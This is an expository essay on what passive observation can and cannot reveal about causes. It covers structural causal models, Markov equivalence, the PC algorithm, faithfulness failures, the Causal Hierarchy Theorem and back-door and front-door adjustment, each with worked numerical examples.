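# What passive observation can and cannot reveal about causes

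## What does it mean to say that data cannot reveal a cause?

Causal inference is the study of how to learn what causes what, and how strongly, from data and assumptions together. People often use data to answer causal questions, such as whether a drug works, whether a policy prevented crimes, or whether an employer discriminated. But much of the available data comes from passive observation, meaning that someone recorded variables as they occurred without setting any of them. The field's central negative result is that different causal structures can produce exactly the same observations. When they do, no amount of passively collected data can distinguish them, so a researcher has to add assumptions or intervene by changing a variable.

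### Models, diagrams and interventions

Asking whether data reveal a causal structure requires a way to write that structure down. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which has one equation per variable, showing how it arises from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model by four ingredients: the background factors, the variables of interest, a function for each of those variables, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Drawing a value for every background factor and then running the functions in order determines all the other variables. Repeating the draw many times produces the distribution that an observer would record.

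These equations have a direction, which ordinary algebra lacks. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives an example from the geneticist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. Wright would write the severity of a symptom as a multiple of the severity of a disease, plus other factors. Solving that equation for the disease makes it look as if the symptom caused the disease. Wright prevented this misreading by drawing an arrow from disease to symptom and none back. Such a drawing is called a causal diagram, which is a graph without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. A diagram's assumptions lie mostly in its missing arrows, because a missing arrow fixes an effect at zero, while an arrow leaves its strength open.

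An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside and so cuts X off from its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged. The assumption that the other equations still hold in the world after the intervention can fail. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026) point out in *Causal Inference* that administering a treatment may change how patients behave, or how someone measures the outcome, in ways that the original equations do not cover.

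A game with two dice shows how observing a value can differ from setting it. Bareinboim and colleagues suppose that an observer learns only the sum of the dice and the difference between them. If the sum is 2, both dice show one, so the difference is zero. If the observer instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is zero with probability 1/6, as it is for any roll of two dice. In symbols, P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) is 1, while P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) is 1/6.

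Pearl sorted causal questions into three kinds, and the dice example separates only two of them. Questions about seeing concern what goes with what, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Questions about doing concern the effects of actions, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in the same case had something been different, such as whether my headache would have gone without the aspirin. Wang and colleagues borrow a bet to show that doing and counterfactuals differ too. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is worth as much as calling tails, but given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, answers to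 questions of one kind do not fully determine the answers to questions of the next.

### A drug that looks good and does harm

In a medical example from the same authors, seeing and doing give answers with opposite signs. A quarter of the patients have an unobserved natural resistance to a disease. Doctors can prescribe a drug that saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every other patient who takes it. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others do.

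The doctors know none of this. They try to treat hypertension with the drug, prescribing it to 90% of patients who have hypertension and 10% of those who don't. But hypertension occurs only in resistant patients, 95% of whom have it, so the doctors unknowingly steer the drug towards the people it helps. In a population of 10,000, the model's probabilities give the following numbers.

| | Resistant patients | Other patients | Overall survival |
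|---|---|---|---|
| Got the drug from their doctor | 2,150, all survive | 750, none survive | 2,150 of 2,900 (0.74) |
| Did not get it | 350, of whom 245 survive | 6,750, of whom 2,025 survive | 2,270 of 7,100 (0.32) |
| If everyone took it | 2,500, all survive | 7,500, none survive | 2,500 of 10,000 (0.25) |
| If no one took it | 2,500, of whom 1,750 survive | 7,500, of whom 2,250 survive | 4,000 of 10,000 (0.40) |

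The top half of the table is what hospital records would show, without the split by resistance. Survival is 0.74 among the treated and 0.32 among the untreated, so the drug appears very effective. The bottom half comes from replacing the prescription equation with a constant. Survival is 0.25 if everyone is treated and 0.40 if no one is. Under the doctors' own prescribing, 4,420 of the 10,000 patients survive. If a health official took the records at face value and made the drug compulsory, 2,500 would survive.

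The 0.74 depends on which patients were treated. Treated patients survive if and only if they are resistant, so their survival rate is the share of resistant people among them. Among the untreated, that share is 5%. Comparing the two groups therefore mostly compares different sorts of patient, not the effects of having or not having the drug.

Resistance here is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. It affects the prescription through hypertension and directly affects survival.

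An analyst who knew that doctors prescribed on blood pressure alone could correct the comparison by comparing treated with untreated patients separately among those with and without hypertension, then averaging the two results in proportion to the size of the groups. This gives the correct 0.25 and 0.40. But the same records also fit a model in which doctors prescribed the drug at random to 29% of patients and the drug itself raises blood pressure, so that 74% of those who take it develop hypertension, against 3% of those who do not. If survival in this second model depends on the drug and on hypertension at the rates in the records, the model reproduces every recorded frequency of treatment, hypertension and survival. It contains no confounder, so treating everyone really would give 0.74, and adjusting for blood pressure would mislead the analyst. Dates on the records might rule out the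 second model, if they showed hypertension coming before the prescription, but the frequencies alone cannot.

Pearl argues that no statistical test can identify confounders. The usual attempt defines a confounder as any variable that correlates with both treatment and outcome, but a variable on the causal path between them, such as blood pressure in the second story, fits that definition and is not a confounder. If any other definition based on correlations worked, researchers could find every confounder in the records, adjust for it and calculate the effect. The two stories about the drug show that the records alone are not enough to do this.

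### What a coin flip changes

If a coin flip decides who gets the drug instead, about 5,000 of the 10,000 patients land in each group, and about 1,250 in each group are resistant, because the flip doesn't depend on resistance. About 1,250 of the treated patients and 2,000 of the untreated patients survive, giving survival rates of 0.25 and 0.40, which is the right answer. The coin flip does physically what the do-operator does on paper. It replaces the doctors' rule with something unrelated to every other variable. This works even if nobody has measured resistance or suspects that it exists.

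Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes the same fact in terms of missing data. Every patient has one outcome with the drug and one without, and we can observe only one of them. In an ideal randomised experiment, where all patients take their assigned treatment and none drop out, the unseen outcomes are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been. That assumption is rarely believable for passive observation. In the hospital records, the vast majority of the missing "with the drug" outcomes belong to patients the drug would have killed.

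Deaton and Cartwright insist in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that randomisation balances the other causes of the outcome only on average, over many hypothetical repetitions of the trial. In any single trial, chance may put too many resistant patients in one group. But this error tends to shrink as trials get larger, and researchers can estimate its likely size, whereas neither is true of the error in the hospital records.

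### Why more data does not help

Those two errors belong to different problems. Estimation is the problem of learning about a distribution from a finite sample, while identification is the problem of learning about the quantity of interest from that distribution and the stated assumptions. The economist Tjalling Koopmans made this distinction in 1949, in a passage that Manski quotes. Koopmans supposed that the researcher knew the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply, and asked what would still be unknown.

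Pearl gives the formal version. A quantity Q is identifiable under assumptions A if any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy A and imply the same distribution P of observations also agree on Q:

P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

The two stories about the drug fail this test because they share the same P, but the survival rate if everyone took the drug is 0.25 in one and 0.74 in the other. If we assume that doctors chose treatment based on blood pressure alone and that the drug came after the hypertension, the second story is ruled out. The effect then becomes identifiable and can be calculated from the records.

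A larger sample would not solve this problem. With 10,000 records, the gap between treated and untreated survival is 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.01. A million records would cut the standard error to about 0.001, but the true effect of treating everyone instead of no one is −0.15, so the extra records would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong number. According to Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can solve an identification problem.

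Bayesian methods, which update prior beliefs with evidence, also cannot reveal a cause from data alone. Pearl observes that the influence of ordinary priors tends to fade as the sample grows, but that of a prior causal assumption remains substantial at any sample size.

### No causes in, no causes out

The slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out", which Bareinboim and colleagues trace to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Her argument for it appears in *Nature's capacities and their measurement* (Cartwright, 1994; first published in 1989), and Freddoso's course notes, *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, lay out the steps. A cause ought to make its effect more probable, but other causes can mask or mimic that increase in the raw probabilities. One therefore has to look within groups of cases that are alike in all the other causes of the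 effect, and forming those groups requires already knowing what the other causes are. Cartwright was arguing against the tradition of David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "nature has kept us at a great distance from all her secrets".

If Papineau (2025) is right in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, drawing a causal conclusion from data requires less prior causal information than the slogan suggests. Suppose that anxiety and body weight are uncorrelated, but that each correlates with hypertension. Assume that variables correlate only when there is a causal link between them, that uncorrelated variables have no such link, and that the study has left out no common cause. It follows that anxiety and weight both cause hypertension, even though no specific causal fact was assumed. The general assumptions are still causal, however, and they can be false. If social class makes people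 both anxious and hypertensive, the correlations may be the same even though anxiety has no effect on blood pressure. Whether to accept a causal conclusion from passive data therefore depends on which assumptions it uses and what reason there is to believe them.

That question is harder to judge when the reasoner is a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far surpasses people at every sort of reasoning. Bareinboim and colleagues note that if a reasoner's language can express only associations, no amount of computation or data will yield conclusions about interventions. But besides associations, existing text and data include the results of experiments and an enormous number of causal claims, some true and some false. How much could a superintelligence learn about what causes what from all of that material, without running experiments of its own?

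## How many different causal structures fit the same observations?

The hospital records of the harmful drug fit two causal explanations, one with a confounder and one without. Observations often fit more than one explanation. For diagrams that leave out no common cause, a theorem from 1990 uses how the arrows meet to give an exact test of whether two diagrams fit the same observations.

### Chains, forks and colliders

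Three variables joined by two causal links can form three patterns. In a chain, X → Y → Z, X affects Z through Y. In a fork, X ← Y → Z, Y is a common cause of X and Z. In a collider, X → Y ← Z, Y is a common effect of X and Z.

In both chains and forks, X and Z correlate overall but are independent among cases with the same value of Y. In the chain, X affects Z only by changing Y, so X does not help predict Z once Y is known. In the fork, X and Z correlate only because Y affects both, so holding Y constant removes the correlation.

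With a collider, X and Z are independent but become dependent when we hold Y constant. Suppose a car may fail to start because its tank is empty, because its battery is flat, or occasionally for some other reason, and that empty tanks and flat batteries are unrelated. Across all cars, knowing whether the tank is empty doesn't help us predict whether the battery is flat. But if a car won't start and its tank is full, a flat battery becomes much more likely. Looking only at drivers who were late for work has a similar but weaker effect, because cars that fail to start make their drivers late.

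A rule called d-separation extends these patterns to diagrams of any size. The rule applies to two variables and a set S of other variables that are held constant. S blocks a path between the two variables if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no direct or indirect effects in S. If S blocks every path, the diagram implies that the two variables are independent given S.

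### One set of frequencies, three structures

Let X be a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. Let Y copy X with probability 0.9 and take the opposite value otherwise, and let Z copy Y in the same way. In 1,000 cases, we should expect all three to agree in about 810, only Z to differ in about 90, only X to differ in about 90, and only Y to differ in about 10.

Reversing the chain, so that Z is the coin flip, Y copies Z, and X copies Y, leaves the expected numbers the same. So does making it a fork, with Y as the coin flip and both X and Z copying it. All three models have one fair coin and two links that each copy correctly with probability 0.9, so the probability of any result depends only on which links copied correctly. However, interventions give different results in the three models.

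| Structure | Z = 1 under do(X = 1) | X = 1 under do(Y = 1) | Z = 1 under do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain X → Y → Z | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reverse chain X ← Y ← Z | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fork X ← Y → Z | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The 0.82 is the probability of two correct copies or two errors, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. Whichever structure is true, a passive observer finds Z = 1 in 82% of the cases where X = 1. The observer therefore cannot tell whether setting X would change Z. An experiment on Y would show which structure is true, because each structure has a different pair of numbers in the last two columns.

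The tie doesn't depend on the 0.9. Bareinboim and colleagues give a general version in which the two links can fail with any probabilities. It follows from Bayes' law, P(x)P(y | x) = P(y)P(x | y), which can be used to turn the probabilities in any chain into those of a fork that produces the same distribution.

### When are two diagrams equivalent?

Two diagrams are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) showed that this is true exactly when the diagrams have the same adjacencies, meaning that arrows join the same pairs of variables regardless of direction, and the same colliders with non-adjacent parents.

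Equivalent diagrams must share these features because the independences determine both. If an arrow joins two variables, they remain dependent whatever else we hold constant, because the direct path between them has no middle variable to block. If no arrow joins them, holding the direct causes of both constant makes them independent. If X and Z are both adjacent to Y but not to each other, Y is a collider exactly when no set containing Y makes X and Z independent. Conversely, Verma and Pearl show that if two diagrams share both features, every unblocked path in one has a counterpart in the other, so they imply the same independences.

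Colliders with adjacent parents don't count, because the diagram implies no independence between those parents that conditioning on the collider could remove. If arrows join all three pairs of variables, for instance, the diagram implies no independences, so each of the six possible orderings fits any data.

With three variables there are 25 possible diagrams, which fall into 11 classes of equivalent diagrams.

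| Links | Diagrams | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 classes of two |
| Two | 12 | 3 classes of three (two chains and a fork) and 3 classes of one (a collider) |
| Three | 6 | 1 class of six |

Unlimited data would therefore identify the exact diagram in only four of the 25 cases, namely the three colliders and the diagram with no links.

*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2001) extends the count by computer to ten variables, where there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes. The ratio of classes to diagrams falls from 0.44 with three variables to 0.268 with ten, and appears to level off near 0.267, which would mean an average of about 3.75 diagrams per class. *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Schmid and Sly, 2022) proves that the ratio tends to a positive constant, and that if we pick a diagram uniformly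 at random, the expected size of its class stays below a fixed limit however many variables there are.

These averages probably make passive observation look more informative than it is. Most diagrams on many variables are dense, with arrows between a large share of the pairs, so a uniform average mostly reflects dense diagrams. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) expect useful real-world structures to be sparse. They proved that in sparse random diagrams, where each variable has only a few neighbours on average, the class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables.

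Their proof relies on arrows that can be reversed without changing any independence. If a variable has no causes, and one of its effects has no other direct cause, the arrow between them can point either way. Sparse diagrams contain many such pairs. If 20 of these pairs share no variables, the arrow in each can be reversed regardless of the others, so the class has at least 2²⁰ members, or more than a million.

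### Recovering a class from data

Verma and Pearl also outline a method, suggested by the theorem, for learning a class from data. The best-known version is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and works as follows.

1. Draw a link between every pair of variables.
2. Test whether each linked pair is independent, at first holding nothing constant, then one other variable, then two, and so on. If a pair passes, delete its link and note which variables the test held constant.
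3. Find every unlinked pair with a common neighbour. If the test that separated the pair did not hold that neighbour constant, the neighbour is a collider, so point both arrows at it.
4. If giving a remaining link one of its two directions would create a new collider or a cycle, give it the other direction. Repeat until nothing changes.

PC can recover every arrow from passive observation alone in an example with four facts about drivers: whether the tank is empty, whether the battery is flat, whether the car fails to start, and whether the driver is late. PC starts with six links, one between each pair. The tank and the battery are independent with nothing held constant, so PC removes the link between them. Holding failure to start constant makes lateness independent of the tank and of the battery, so PC removes those two links as well. The three remaining links all meet at failure to start.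 PC separated the tank from the battery without holding failure to start constant, so both of their arrows point to it. The last link must then run from failure to start to lateness, because the opposite direction would create a new collider.

With the coin data, the PC algorithm deletes the link between X and Z because the two are independent when Y is held constant. Y is therefore not a collider, and PC has no rule that gives the remaining links a direction. Its output, X – Y – Z, represents the chain (X → Y → Z), its reverse (X ← Y ← Z) and the fork (X ← Y → Z).

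Longer chains leave more possibilities. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) simulated diagrams with 50 variables in a row and no colliders. Each belongs to a class of 50 diagrams that fit the same observations, because all the arrows could lead away from any one of the variables. From 1,000 samples, a recent algorithm called FLOP found the right links, but their directions came from picking a member of the class at random. An algorithm that also used the shape of the noise did better, but it required a further assumption.

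### When effects cancel

In step 2, PC takes every independence to mean that there is no arrow. This is valid only under faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the diagram rather than from effects that cancel exactly.

*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) shows how cancellation can hide an effect. Let X be the number of cigarettes someone smokes in a year, Y a measure of later disease, and Z an unobserved common cause. Each variable has a variance of 1.

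X = aZ + noise

Y = bX + cZ + noise

Consider a linear model with standardized variables in which smoking (X) affects a disease (Y) with strength b, and a third factor affects smoking with strength a and the disease with strength c. The correlation between X and Y is b + ac. If a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72, the correlation is zero. In this imaginary population, smoking does considerable harm, but the factor that makes people smoke also protects them from the disease by just enough to cancel the correlation. An analyst who assumed faithfulness, which rules out such exact cancellations, would conclude that smoking has no effect on the disease.

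The usual defence of faithfulness is that b would have to equal −ac exactly, which would have probability zero if the three numbers came from any smooth probability distribution. But some systems exist to produce cancellation. A good thermostat turns up the heating on cold days by just enough to keep a room at 20 degrees, so heating and room temperature are uncorrelated even though the heating warms the room.

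Near-cancellation can mislead anyone with a finite sample, even where exact cancellation is ruled out. If b is 0.73 instead of 0.72, the correlation between smoking and disease is 0.01, and faithfulness holds. But in a sample of 10,000 people the standard error of a correlation is about 0.01, so a standard test will usually miss the correlation and the analyst will again infer that smoking is harmless. A sample of a million people would be enough to detect that correlation, but not the correlation of 0.0001 that results if b is 0.7201.

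Robins and colleagues proved that this problem has no general solution when there may be hidden common causes. For any one faithful model, the probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows, which statisticians call pointwise consistency. But no test is uniformly consistent, meaning that no sample size keeps the error small for all faithful models at once. Detecting the correlation wouldn't reveal the effect of smoking either. It would only change the verdict from "no effect" to "no conclusion", since the unobserved Z might explain the correlation.

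Even when every common cause is measured, dependences can cancel out and hide a causal link. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) shows this with three variables. Suppose that A raises B with strength 0.4, A raises C with strength 0.8, B raises C with strength 0.5, and each variable has independent noise with a variance of 1. C is a collider, meaning an effect of both A and B, so holding it constant creates a negative dependence between them. This exactly offsets the positive dependence from A's effect on B, because 0.4 = 0.8 × 0.5. PC therefore deletes the link between A and B and returns A – C – B, which wrongly rules out C being an effect of both.

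More variables create more opportunities for cancellation. With ten variables, there are 45 pairs and 256 sets of other variables to hold constant for each pair, which makes 11,520 correlations that might come close to zero by accident. Uhler and colleagues asked what share of possible effect strengths brings at least one correlation within a small distance of zero when the diagram doesn't require it to be zero. They found that near-cancellations take up a surprisingly large share of the space of possible strengths, although exact cancellations take up no volume in it. The share was large even with ten variables, an average of two neighbours each, and a distance as small as 0.01.

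Recent experiments fit this. In tests for *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2025), PC did poorly even at finding the links, let alone their directions, as the number of variables grew. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) presents a more cautious variant of PC that draws fewer conclusions. On simulated data with built-in cancellations, it made almost no false discoveries, while PC and two other standard algorithms made errors. On 10,000 measurements from a laboratory light tunnel with 11 variables and a known causal diagram, its overall performance was only competitive with theirs.

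*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* replies to Robins and colleagues by adopting a different version of faithfulness, under which uniform consistency is possible. Kugler and colleagues compare ordinary faithfulness with a version about correlations instead of independences. They show that neither version implies the other and that data cannot test either, and they argue that researchers prefer the ordinary one mainly by convention. An analyst who uses PC therefore relies on an assumption that more passive data cannot test.

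### What hidden variables add

When hidden common causes are possible, more structures fit the same data. Two variables could be correlated because one affects the other, because a hidden variable affects both, or through some mixture of these. An extension of PC called FCI allows for hidden common causes, so its conclusions are weaker. In the car example, FCI would leave open whether an empty tank stops the car from starting or something hidden causes both. The data would still rule out the possibility that failing to start empties the tank.

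Surprisingly, we can still conclude that failure to start causes lateness. If lateness affected starting, or if a hidden variable affected both, failure to start would be a collider between the tank and lateness. Holding it constant would then make the tank and lateness dependent, but in the data it makes them independent. So if faithfulness holds, passive observation can sometimes establish that one thing causes another even when there may be hidden confounders.

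This requires a fortunate pattern of independences, however. Jahn and colleagues proved that a diagram with hidden confounders, picked uniformly at random, belongs to a class whose expected size is at least exponential in the square of the number of variables. Density doesn't help here, although it does when there are no hidden variables. Even the adjacencies can differ within a class, because adding an arrow between two variables that share a hidden cause may leave every independence unchanged. Jahn and colleagues also found exponentially large classes for random diagrams with feedback loops.

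With hidden variables, however, structures that imply the same independences can differ in the distributions they can produce. Suppose each pair among A, B and C has its own hidden cause, and no arrows join A, B and C directly. This structure implies no independences, but under it A, B and C cannot be three fair coins that always agree. If A always equals B, then A cannot depend on the cause it shares only with C, because B does not depend on that cause. If A also always equals C, then A cannot depend on the cause it shares only with B. A would therefore never vary, as a fair coin must. Three fair coins that always agree must have some other structure, such as one hidden cause that affects all three.

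*The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2025) groups causal structures by the distributions they can produce, considering only structures that respect a fixed order of the measured variables. With three measured variables there are 15 classes, and conditional independences alone identify ten of them. With four variables, they identify fewer than 10% of the classes. Telling the others apart requires further constraints, many of which are inequalities like those physicists use to test quantum mechanics. Standard algorithms such as PC and FCI ignore these constraints, so passive data can contain more causal information than these algorithms extract.

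### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Even if an analyst extracted everything the observations contain, some causal questions would almost always remain unanswered. This follows from the Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which allows for any equations and any hidden variables. For almost every model, there is another that implies the same observations but different effects of interventions, and one that implies the same observations and effects of interventions but different counterfactuals.

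Passive observation never determines the effects of all interventions, so for the step from seeing to doing, the claim holds without "almost." *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) states this in a separate proposition. One can prove it by building models that fit the same data but differ in the effects of some intervention.

In one rival model, a hidden variable picks a card from a deck, and the card sets the value of every measured variable, such as "hypertension, drug, survived". With the right mix of cards, this model reproduces any distribution of the measured variables, even though none of them affects any other. Changing "no drug" to "drug" on a card leaves its entry for survival the same. For the hospital records of the harmful drug, the model gives a survival rate of 0.44 whether everyone or no one takes the drug, while the two earlier stories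 gave 0.25 and 0.74 if everyone takes it.

If two measured variables X and Y are dependent, another rival model treats that dependence as entirely causal. It orders the variables with X first and lets each later variable depend on the ones before it, with no confounders and with probabilities that match the frequencies in the data. In this model, setting X changes the probabilities for Y just as observing X does, whereas in the deck of cards model, setting X has no effect on Y. The two models fit the same data but give different results for setting X, so whatever the true model is, at least one of them must be wrong about that intervention.

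This argument works only if there is some dependence in the data. If there is none, the proof adds an effect that passive observation cannot detect. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate such an effect with two hidden fair coins per patient. Suppose doctors treat a patient exactly when the coins match, and patients fare as follows.

| Coins | Treated? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
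| Heads, heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heads, tails | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tails, heads | No | No | Yes |
| Tails, tails | Yes | No | No |

Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated, yet 3/4 would recover if everyone received the treatment. It helps only the patients with tails and heads, who never get it. The same records fit a second model, in which one coin determines treatment, the other determines recovery, and the treatment has no effect, so only half would recover if everyone received it. Anyone who assumed faithfulness would choose the second model, and would be wrong if the table were true.

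The step from experiments to counterfactuals needs the word "almost" because it has exceptions. If Y always equals X with no noise, for example, experiments settle every counterfactual. Such models have measure zero, which means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being one of them. But researchers usually give the same argument for ignoring failures of faithfulness, and near-failures turned out to be common.

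Ibeling and Icard also show that even someone who could run every conceivable experiment could not statistically verify an assumption that would generally allow counterfactuals to be inferred from experiments. Verifying a hypothesis, in their sense, requires a series of tests that keeps the risk of wrongly accepting it below some bound and, if it is true, becomes certain to accept it given enough data. Such tests exist only if the hypothesis, when true, also holds for every distribution close enough to the true one. But every model in which experiments settle the counterfactuals has models arbitrarily close to it in which they do not.

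### What computation and assumptions can change

More computing power would help with part of this problem. Ten variables have about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible diagrams, and inequality constraints are hard to find, so a more powerful reasoner could search more structures and rule out some that today's algorithms leave open. But it could not rule out a structure that produces exactly the observed distribution. In the coin example, a reasoner with unlimited data and computing power would know every probability exactly, but would still need some other basis, such as a preference for simpler models, to choose between the chain that gives 0.82 and the fork that gives 0.5.

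The theorem does not forbid causal inference, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. It covers every model that fits the data, including the deck of cards, and assumptions rule out some of those models. An assumption can be a general one such as faithfulness, a restriction on the form of the equations, or a single fact. In the coin example, faithfulness and the absence of hidden common causes leave the chain, its reverse and the fork. Someone who also knew that Y does not affect X could rule out the reverse chain and the fork, and the passive data alone would then give the correct 0.82.

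## When can an effect be calculated without running an experiment?

Using a full causal diagram requires assuming far more than the single fact that settled the coin example. With a diagram, an analyst can often calculate an effect from passive data even when some variables are hidden.

### Closing the back door

In the hospital records of the harmful drug, resistance helped patients survive and, through its effect on hypertension, led doctors to prescribe the drug. The diagram therefore contains the path drug ← hypertension ← resistance → survival. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, calls any path that starts with an arrow into the treatment a back-door path. Such paths can make treatment and outcome correlate even if the treatment has no effect. A set of variables Z meets his back-door criterion for a treatment X and an outcome Y if it blocks every back-door path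 between them and includes no variable that X affects.

If Z meets the criterion, the effect of X follows in three steps. The laws of probability allow us to split the result of an intervention by the value of Z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

X doesn't affect Z, so setting X leaves Z's distribution alone, and P(z | do(x)) = P(z). Among cases with the same value of Z, no back-door path is open, so setting X gives the same result as observing it, and P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). Substituting both gives the adjustment formula:

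P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) averages the same terms but weights each group z by P(z | x) instead of P(z).

Hypertension meets the criterion in the first story about the drug. These are the records for 40,000 patients, split by hypertension.

| | Patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 9,500 | 8,550 of 8,550 (1.00) | 665 of 950 (0.70) |
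| No hypertension | 30,500 | 50 of 3,050 (0.016) | 8,415 of 27,450 (0.307) |
| Everyone | 40,000 | 8,600 of 11,600 (0.74) | 9,080 of 28,400 (0.32) |

Hypertensive patients make up 23.75% of the population but 74% of those who got the drug. Weighting each group's survival rate by its share of the population gives overall survival of 0.2375 × 1.00 + 0.7625 × 0.016 = 0.25 if everyone takes the drug, and 0.2375 × 0.70 + 0.7625 × 0.307 = 0.40 if no one does. Both results are correct even though resistance, the actual confounder, was not measured, because hypertension lies on the only path from resistance to the prescription. But the method needs treated and untreated patients in every group. If doctors had given the drug to every hypertensive patient, there would have been no records from which to calculate the 0.70 survival rate for untreated hypertensive patients.

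Adjusting for more variables can create bias. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) includes a diagram in which a variable measured before treatment is a collider on a back-door path. Adjusting for that variable alone opens the path and creates bias, so the analyst also has to adjust for another variable on the path.

### Going through the front door

Sometimes the confounder is hidden and no measured variable blocks its path. Pearl showed that measuring a variable between treatment and outcome can then be enough to calculate the effect. His example is smoking, tar in the lungs and lung cancer, with a hidden gene that might both make people crave nicotine and give them cancer. Suppose that half of a population smokes, and that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have heavy tar deposits. Suppose also that the cancer rates are as follows (the numbers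 are invented, and far higher than real ones):

| | Heavy tar | Little tar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Non-smokers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The overall rates differ by 0.46, but the gene may explain some of that. The front-door method splits the problem in two.

1. **Smoking to tar.** The only back-door path runs through the gene and cancer, and cancer is a collider that blocks it. The raw figures of 90% and 10% are therefore the effect of smoking on tar.
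2. **Tar to cancer.** The back-door path is tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, and smoking blocks it. Adjusting for smoking gives a cancer rate of 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55 with heavy tar, and 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35 with little.

If everyone smoked, the cancer rate would be 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.53. If no one did, it would be 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.37. Smoking therefore raises the rate by 0.16, and the gene accounts for the rest of the 0.46. As a formula, with z for tar and x′ running over smokers and non-smokers:

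P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

The formula depends on the assumption that smoking causes cancer only through tar, which Pearl says the analyst has to believe. It would misstate the effect if smoke also harmed the lungs in some other way, or if something hidden, such as dirty air at work, caused both tar and cancer. The historical case against smoking rested on other evidence.

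### When the diagram leaves no way through

Suppose the records contain only smoking (X) and cancer (Y), and the diagram has an arrow from X to Y and a hidden cause of both. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, use two small models to prove that no method can calculate the effect from these records. In both models, a hidden fair coin sets X to 1 on heads and 0 on tails. In the first model, Y is 1 only when X doesn't match the coin. In the second, Y is always 0. Without an intervention, X always matches the coin, so Y is always 0 and both models produce the same data. But if someone sets X to 1, it fails to match the coin half the time, so the probability that Y = 1 is 0.5 in the first model and 0 in the second.

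Assuming faithfulness would rule out the first of these models, because its effect cancels exactly. But in general the effect still could not be calculated, because when X and Y correlate, any part of the correlation could come from the hidden cause.

For larger diagrams, Pearl introduced the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities. Each rule applies when the diagram, with certain arrows erased, passes a d-separation test.

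- Rule 1 removes an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome once the intervention is in place.
- Rule 2 exchanges setting a variable for observing it, if every back-door path from that variable to the outcome is blocked.
- Rule 3 removes an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

The derivation of the adjustment formula used rule 3 of do-calculus to turn P(z | do(x)) into P(z), and rule 2 to turn P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). Whenever the rules can remove every "do" from an expression, the analyst can use passive data to calculate the result.

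In 1995 it was an open question whether three rules were enough. Shpitser and Pearl proved that they are, as did Huang and Valtorta (2012) in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. This property, called completeness, means that if the rules cannot remove every "do", then two models exist that match the diagram and the data but differ in the effect. No other method can therefore calculate the effect from the same diagram and data. Shpitser and Pearl also give an algorithm that either finds a formula for the effect or shows that none exists.

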